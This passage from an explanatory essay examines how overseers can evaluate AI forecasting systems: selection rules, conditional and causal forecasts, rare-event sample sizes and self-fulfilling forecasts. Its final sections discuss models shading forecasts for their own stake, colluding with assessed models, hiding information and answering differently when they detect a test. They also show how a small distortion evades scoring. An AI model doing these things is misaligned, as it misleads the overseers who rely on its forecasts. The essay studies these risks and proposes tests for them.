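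The forecasts did not change, so the whole improvement came from selection. But a score of 0.258 is still worse than always saying 50%. One likely reason is that the system traded only where it thought the price was wrong, and those cases include a disproportionate share of its own mistakes. The forecasts that disagreed most with the price seem to have been the worst. When the researchers made each stake proportional to the disagreement, the loss grew from 10.7% to 55.5% of the money staked.

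The 42 remaining trades lost 4.7% with equal stakes and made 15.9% with the system's own method of sizing stakes. Neither figure replaces a comparison of the system's Brier scores with the market's, because profit and accuracy can diverge (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026, *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*). In one of the paper's examples, the price is 50%, the true probability is 60% and the forecast is 90%. The forecast is three times as far from the true probability as the price is, but a trader who follows it and buys at 50 cents can still expect to make 10 cents.

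### Predicting performance before any outcome is known

All these rules need resolved questions. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) tried to do without them in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*. They gave four models, the strongest of which was GPT-4o, rows from 31 data tables as text and asked for probabilities, such as the chance that a flight would be late or that a patient had diabetes. They also used other columns as targets, which raised the number of tasks to 316. They then looked for signs, visible without the answers, that a model's probabilities would rank cases well on a given task. They measured ranking by the AUROC of the probabilities themselves.

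The best sign was how widely a model's probabilities varied between cases. This differs from dispersion because each case has only one forecast. Across the 31 original tasks, this spread explained 60% of the variation in AUROC for GPT-4o and 27% for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o mini's AUROC averaged 0.84 on tasks where its probabilities had a standard deviation of at least 0.4, compared with 0.72 on all tasks.

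There is a simple reason to expect this. If forecasts are calibrated and average m, their expected Brier score is

m(1 − m) − (variance of the forecasts).

The first term is the score from giving every case the average frequency, so the variance is exactly the improvement on that baseline. The models in the study were poorly calibrated, with a median ECE of 0.24 for GPT-4o mini, so the spread of their forecasts was only a rough guide to that improvement. An overseer could still check the spread on a batch of unresolved questions. If an AI gives all 200 questions probabilities between 10% and 15%, its forecasts can hardly be much better than using the average frequency for every question.

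The models' ratings of their own ability at a task were unrelated to performance for the smaller models, and for GPT-4o they predicted performance less well than the spread did. Success on other columns of the same table was also a poor guide. Only 19% of the variation in GPT-4o mini's AUROC was between tables, and the rest was between tasks within a table. But the share between tables rose to 53% when Ren and colleagues divided each AUROC by that of a conventional model trained on the real answers, because much of the variation within tables came from some columns being easier to predict than others.

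These models are from 2023 and 2024, and their training data may have included the public tables. The approach can also fail. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) tried to predict how well a model would reproduce opinion polls, using only the wording of each query and the group it asked about. For one of two prompting methods, the fitted predictors did worse on new queries than assuming average performance.

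*Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* tests another feature that an overseer can check in advance, how well a model recalls the ten most similar past events. The analysis compares four models on the same question, so the question's difficulty doesn't affect the comparison. A model that recalled all ten correctly had an expected loss 0.065 lower than one that recalled none. Recalling the wrong outcome predicted worse forecasts than recalling nothing. Recall could help an overseer choose between AI systems, but it doesn't show when any of them improves on a base rate, and the researchers did not turn it into a rule and test it on later questions.

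### How few rules have faced later questions

Very few studies fit a rule on earlier questions and score it on later ones. The closest is still the 2024 test by Halawi and colleagues, in which the advantage from the best single condition almost vanished on the test questions. This result is a good reason to distrust any rule scored only on the questions used to develop it.

The 2026 work provides less evidence. *TimeSeek* proposes learning such a rule but doesn't fit one. *Do Your Own Research* chose one feature in advance, a market price between 30% and 70%, and its trained model's advantage was concentrated on the 104 questions in that range. Gu and colleagues ran a trading agent on Kalshi for a month and excluded one category of questions because models had done worse on it in earlier data. They applied this rule to new questions, but the agent placed no bets in the excluded category,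 so its returns can't show whether excluding it helped.

### What a sound test would look like

The overseer should record every feature when the AI makes its forecast, because searches repeated later can reveal the outcome. When Tao and colleagues repeated their searches after the questions had resolved, the results nearly revealed the outcome for up to 92% of the questions, despite date filters. An AI sampled ten times on such results would give the same correct answer each time, so agreement between samples would look like an excellent predictor of accuracy. The tournaments avoid this problem by using live questions, whose outcomes aren't yet known.

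The next step is to split the questions by time. The overseer might fit the rule on 1 July, using only questions that have resolved by then, and apply it unchanged to questions asked afterwards. The score should cover every question whose scheduled closing date has passed, rather than every question that has resolved, because questions that resolve early often resolve "yes".

The results should then show the error of the whole system at each level of coverage, with the baseline supplying the forecasts that the rule declines. For the three groups above, they would look like this:

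| Coverage | Lowest excess error first | Lowest raw error first | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.130 |
| 33% | 0.117 | 0.133 | 0.128 |
| 67% | 0.120 | 0.120 | 0.126 |
| 100% | 0.123 | 0.123 | 0.123 |

A useful rule has to beat both the random order and the best score possible without features, which here is 0.123, from always using the AI. The comparison should also include a fixed mixture of the AI and the baseline, because it may do better than either and requires setting only one number.

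Finally, the margins of error have to allow for linked outcomes. Tao and colleagues kept at most one question per event, which is the simplest solution but discards data. The overseer can instead resample whole events, drawing them at random with replacement, keeping all the questions from each, and recalculating the gain, thousands of times over. The middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval.

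Treating related questions as independent can change the test's conclusion. Suppose the excess-error rule is applied to 300 new questions and again lowers the average error from 0.130 to 0.117. If the questions were independent, the 95% interval for the gain would run from about 0.003 to 0.023. If they came in sets of five about the same event, with a correlation of 0.5 between the gains within a set, the standard error would be √3 times larger and the interval would run from −0.004 to 0.031, which includes zero. The overseer would then need about 500 questions, instead of about 170, to distinguish a gain of this size from zero.

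## Whether a good record carries over to unusual or high-stakes questions

When a rule is tested on later questions, the test covers only those that resolved in time. Good Judgment notes that the ForecastBench questions with known outcomes skew towards the shortest horizons and towards dataset questions. Overseers often need other kinds of forecasts, such as what will follow if a government adopts a policy, whether a disaster will happen, or what AI will be able to do in ten years. Sempere (2023) argued in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* that even excellent human forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions.

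Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking two commercial AI systems, FutureSearch and Preseen, about a US–China treaty to slow down AI. The systems gave it a 1% and a 2.2% chance. The writer, who belongs to a movement working for such a treaty, set the forecasts aside because the question seemed to lie outside what these systems are good at. That may be right, since there is little data on how they handle long-term, society-wide or very strange events. But anyone can use the same reason to dismiss a forecast they dislike, so an overseer should decide which questions lie outside a system's tested range before seeing its answers.

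### Conditional and causal forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an event B if another event A happens:

P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A).

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions in about late 2025. The systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, apparently because they did not fully understand what conditional questions mean. Alexander gives no scores. The experts he interviewed think AI is still behind the top superforecasters on these questions but expect gradual improvement, and they are preparing a benchmark. Until the benchmark has results, a good record on ordinary questions is only weak evidence that a system will forecast well on conditional ones.

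Scores also accumulate slowly, because nobody can score a conditional forecast unless its condition comes true. If each condition has a 10% chance, an overseer needs about 2,000 questions to get 200 it can score.

A consistency check can catch some misunderstandings sooner. Suppose an AI gives event A a 40% chance and gives both A and B happening a 20% chance. The probability of B given A should then be 50%. If the AI answers 20%, it may have mistaken the conditional question for one about both events.

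No such check shows whether a conditional forecast answers the question that matters for a decision, which is usually what A would cause. Alexander's example is an election that one party may win because the economy is already bad. To put numbers on it, suppose there is a 50% chance that the economy is weakening. The opposition wins 80% of the time if it is and 20% of the time if it isn't. A recession follows 60% of the time in a weakening economy and 10% of the time otherwise, whoever wins. Then

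P(recession given an opposition win) = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50,

P(recession given a government win) = 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20.

Both forecasts are correct and differ by 30 percentage points, even though the election has no effect on the economy. To estimate the election's effect, a forecaster has to hold the background fixed and weight each state of the economy by its overall probability, which gives 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35 for either winner.

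The experts Alexander interviewed suggested that AI could do this with many background conditions at once. Ten yes/no conditions make 1,024 combinations, far too many for human forecasters but manageable for an AI. At least one company tries something similar, though Alexander knows of no study of how well it works. The list of conditions must include every important common cause of A and B and leave out the consequences of A. A forecaster who forgot the weakening economy would misjudge the effect by the full 30 points, and checking forecasts against outcomes would never reveal the error, because the conditional forecasts would be perfectly calibrated.

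The institute plans to measure all three kinds of forecast with Freeciv, a free strategy game in the style of *Civilization*. Researchers can save a game and replay it from that point many times. The share of all runs in which B happens gives its ordinary probability, and the share of runs with A in which B also happens gives its conditional probability. To find the causal effect of A on B, they reload the save, change only A, and replay the game. A thousand replays would estimate a 30% probability to within about 1.4 percentage points (one standard error), so the researchers could measure how far a forecast is from the true probability with much less noise than if they had only a single outcome.

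Alexander defends using the game by arguing that, although real events are harder to forecast, the gap between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts may be similar in both settings. This is still an assumption. A game has fixed rules that a model can learn, whereas in politics the forecaster often doesn't know which causes to consider.

### Forecasts of AI progress

In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave about a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, according to Alexander. Mathematicians had solved only one of these seven problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to a second, about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, after about 10,000 AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours (Daily Baltic, *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed*, 2026). On 20 November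 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. Independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof-checking programs, according to Williams (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026).

Events with a 5% chance happen one time in twenty, so a single miss can't show that the forecasters were badly calibrated. It should still change an overseer's mind somewhat. Suppose the overseer was 90% sure that 5% was about right and thought there was a 10% chance that the true figure was 50%. After the event, the probability of the higher figure is

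(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 53%.

This calculation assumes that the overseer chose the question in advance. People tend to quote the forecasts that missed, and among 20 independent events with a 5% chance each, at least one happens 64% of the time. The Riemann proof also adds less evidence than a second independent miss would, because both results reflect the same rise in AI's mathematical ability.

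The wording of a question can matter as much as the forecaster's view of AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland gives a 2% chance that AI will solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2027. His figure is so low because the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, recognises a solution only after it has been published, two more years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it. Mayland's forecast may therefore score very well even though AI solved two of the problems in 2026. For 2030, when the rule matters less, he gave 40%, while the median forecasts of a panel's experts and its superforecasters were both about 20%. Metaculus (2024) asks when an AI working independently will have such a proof published in a peer-reviewed journal, and the median answer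 of 17 forecasters was December 2035. An overseer who read either the 2% or the 2035 date as a forecast of what AI can do would have been badly misled.

Claude's own forecast failed more plainly. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an exchange in which Claude gave the hypothesis a 0.05% chance of being proved within a 40-day window and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". A simple base rate gives a similar figure. The problem had been open for 167 years, and Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, gives 1/169 a year, or about 0.06% for 40 days. But that record comes from a time when only people worked on the problem. When Claude later reviewed the forecast, it identified a different error as the biggest, which was not considering why someone would be asking. This is a single exchange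 that people shared because it was funny, so it can't show how often such failures happen, but it does show that a confident forecast and a long historical record can support the same wrong answer after conditions have changed.

The evidence for systematic error comes from many more forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with 18 months of progress and finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, while AI experts underestimated it less. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem of Millennium difficulty in about 2054. Todd, who had been more optimistic than most, expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026.

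Cotra (2026) gives another example in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January, Cotra's median forecast was that by the end of the year the best model would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. By early March, the estimated task length at that success rate was already about 12 hours, up from five, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

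These misses are less independent than they look. Paleka and colleagues, in their paper on pitfalls in evaluation, imagine a forecaster who faces an evenly balanced presidential election, picks a winner, and bases every other political forecast on that guess. They point out that this forecaster has a 50% chance of an excellent record and is more likely to top a benchmark than a calibrated forecaster is. Forecasts of AI progress also depend on a shared guess. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and that many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between that trend and the older one. People who assumed the faster trend would last were right about many benchmarks at once, but those forecasts all depended on the same assumption.

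Forecasters have also often overestimated AI progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, calculate that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations from benchmarks with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the length of research tasks that AI completes with 80% success. The extrapolated length was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Early AI researchers were too optimistic as well. Open Philanthropy (2016) cites an account that John McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine within a decade.

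Much of this conflict comes from comparing different quantities. Forecasts of benchmark scores and mathematical results have recently been too low, while some forecasts of AI's practical work have been far too high. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, as Todd acknowledges. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) argues that the people with the best records on AI capabilities have done much worse on politics, geopolitics and culture. An overseer who raised every forecast of AI progress could therefore repeat the mistake of the recalibration that failed on Kalshi. Traders may already have overcorrected. After the Riemann proof, the market's probability that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% in about a week, which Mowshowitz calls an overreaction.

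Newer and more capable models might not solve the problem. PulseAugur's *More capable LLMs make worse forecasts on specific risk-heavy tasks* summarises an experiment with simulated epidemics and real data from finance and public health. More capable models tended to give worse forecasts where growth accelerated or the underlying process could change abruptly. The only models named in the summary are from the older Llama 3.1 family, so the result may not hold for the systems of late 2026. If it does, a model's rank on ordinary questions could be a misleading guide to how well it forecasts on the questions where a warning matters most.

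### How many cases a rare event needs

Suppose one AI gives each of many events a 1% chance and another gives each of them 3%. Over 100 events, the first forecast implies one occurrence on average and the second implies three, but chance could easily produce a difference that small. A reasonable test needs about 260 independent cases, with the overseer rejecting the 1% forecast if six or more of the events happen. This test wrongly rejects the 1% forecast about 5% of the time if the true rate is 1%, and wrongly keeps it about 20% of the time if the true rate is 3%. Telling 0.1% from 0.3% equally well takes about 2,600 cases.

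Brier scores don't solve this problem. Each time an event doesn't happen, the 1% forecast scores better than the 3% forecast by 0.0008. When an event does happen, the 1% forecast scores worse by 0.0392, which cancels the gain from 49 cases in which the event didn't happen.

Disasters are too rare to provide a large sample of outcomes for checking forecasts. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median specialist put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Even if the risk were 1.5% every year, there would still be about a 5% chance of going almost 200 years without such an epidemic.

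AI systems now routinely produce forecasts of this kind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces AIRO, a dashboard that takes the median forecast of four leading models. In September 2026, that median was a 6% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. The four forecasts ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, and human experts who had answered a similar question gave 2%.

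A measure of agreement that works on ordinary questions can be misleading for this range. The forecasts lie within six percentage points of one another, which would count as close agreement on most election questions, but the highest is five times the lowest. If a precaution is worth taking only when the risk is above 3%, an overseer would take it based on the highest forecast but not the lowest. Measuring the spread in ratios or log-odds would reveal the disagreement, but the overseer would need a new threshold for close agreement and would have few outcomes to base it on.

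Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes testing AI forecasters on related events that happen more often, such as security incidents short of disaster. This would help, but it wouldn't test whether the AI can predict how often such incidents lead to disaster. Suppose the chance of a serious laboratory incident in a given year is 30%. If 1% of such incidents lead to a disaster, the annual risk of disaster is 0.3%, and if 5% do, it is 1.5%. An AI could have an excellent record on incidents and still be wrong about the risk of disaster by a factor of five.

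### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Abaluck proposes letting AI forecasts trigger regulation. Forecasting models with access to AI companies' code and research notes would estimate the chance of specific disasters if development went ahead, and a high enough estimate would lead to a pause. Abaluck concedes that forecasts of each policy's effects are in principle more relevant to the decision. Forecasts of what happens if development goes ahead can show that some action is needed, but not which one.

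Forecasts used to decide whether to release a model would also affect their own record. If an estimate above 10% stops a company from releasing a model, nobody can score the forecast of what would happen after release. The record then contains only the estimates that were low enough to allow a release. A system that constantly raised false alarms could therefore have the same record as one whose alarms were all justified.

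Publishing a forecast can also change the outcome directly. Suppose a published probability q of a bank run frightens depositors, making the true probability p(q) = 0.1 + 0.6q. The only accurate forecast is 25%, because 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.25. Its expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. A forecast of 0% leaves a 10% chance of a run but has an expected score of 0.10. The Brier score, which normally rewards honesty, therefore rewards an AI in this case for saying that a run is impossible.

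A different scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast closer to the truth. Suppose the AI earns e^(kq) × (1 + k(1 − q)) if the event happens and e^(kq) × (1 − kq) if it doesn't, where k is a positive number that the overseer chooses and higher scores are better. With no influence on the event, the AI does best by reporting the true probability. With influence, setting the derivative of the expected score to zero gives

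q − p(q) = p′(q)/k,

where p′(q) is the rate at which the true chance rises with the forecast. For the bank run, p′(q) is 0.6. With k = 10 the best-scoring forecast is 40%, and the true chance is then 34%. With k = 100 they are 26.5% and 25.9%.

This rule also has drawbacks. With k = 10, the forecast is off by only six points, but the rule rewards the AI for making a run more likely than it would be under an accurate forecast. Swapping the roles of "run" and "no run" in the formula reverses this incentive, giving a forecast of 10% and a true chance of 16%. The overseer can therefore at least choose the safer direction. With k = 100, the scores span more than 40 powers of ten, and a few high forecasts would outweigh the rest of the record.

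An overseer could instead withhold a random share of the forecasts and score only those. A forecast that nobody sees can't affect the outcome, so the AI would score best by honestly predicting what will happen if nobody reacts. This may be acceptable for routine business questions, but for a possible epidemic it would mean deliberately withholding some warnings.

### When the model has a stake in the forecast

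An AI might also shade a forecast because of how people will use it. AIRO asks leading models about catastrophes caused by AI and about humanity losing control to it, and the answers could affect how governments treat those models and their developers. Abaluck warns that the forecasting models could collude with the models they assess, and that companies or their models could hide information from the forecasting models. The proposed safeguards include using forecasting models from several sources and not telling the companies which ones are used. These are arguments about what could happen, and Abaluck reports no experiment in which a model shaded a forecast.

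It would take many outcomes to reveal a small distortion in an AI's forecasts. Suppose the true risk is 12%, a pause begins if the forecast reaches 10%, and the AI forecasts 9%. The error prevents the pause, but it worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.03² = 0.0009. Detecting a difference of that size at two standard errors takes about 1,900 independent cases.

Three of AIRO's four models gave a higher probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 than the human experts did, and the fourth, Claude Opus 5, gave a slightly lower one. This is mild evidence against the idea that such models generally understate the dangers of AI, but nobody knows the true risk, and the human figure could be too low.

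If a model has a stake in a forecast, repeated samples would not reveal the resulting bias, because they would all share it. Checking whether its answers to related questions are consistent would also miss the bias if the model slanted every answer to match. Models from different developers might have different biases, but they could all have a similar stake in a forecast that governments will use to decide how strictly to regulate AI.

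Researchers could test whether the stakes bias a model's forecasts by varying the stakes while keeping the evidence the same. They could give the model a file on an unreleased AI system and ask for the chance of a serious incident. In some runs the file would name the model's own developer, in others a competitor, and in others it would say that nobody will act on the answer. Researchers would need to swap the company names across many files, because real differences between companies could justify different forecasts. Any remaining gap would show bias without anyone having to know whether an incident occurred, though a model that detected the test might answer differently in actual use.

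Systems can also share an assumption when they have no stake in the outcome. Astral Codex Ten's writer asked for the chance that a new project would halve the rate of colds by 2040. FutureSearch gave 7%, Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. FutureSearch described the goal as an extraordinarily high bar "without transformative AI acceleration". If the other two forecasts rest on the same assumption about AI progress, their agreement is little evidence that the assumption is true. The overseer can ask each system again, once assuming slow progress in AI and once assuming fast progress, to see how much the forecast depends on that assumption.
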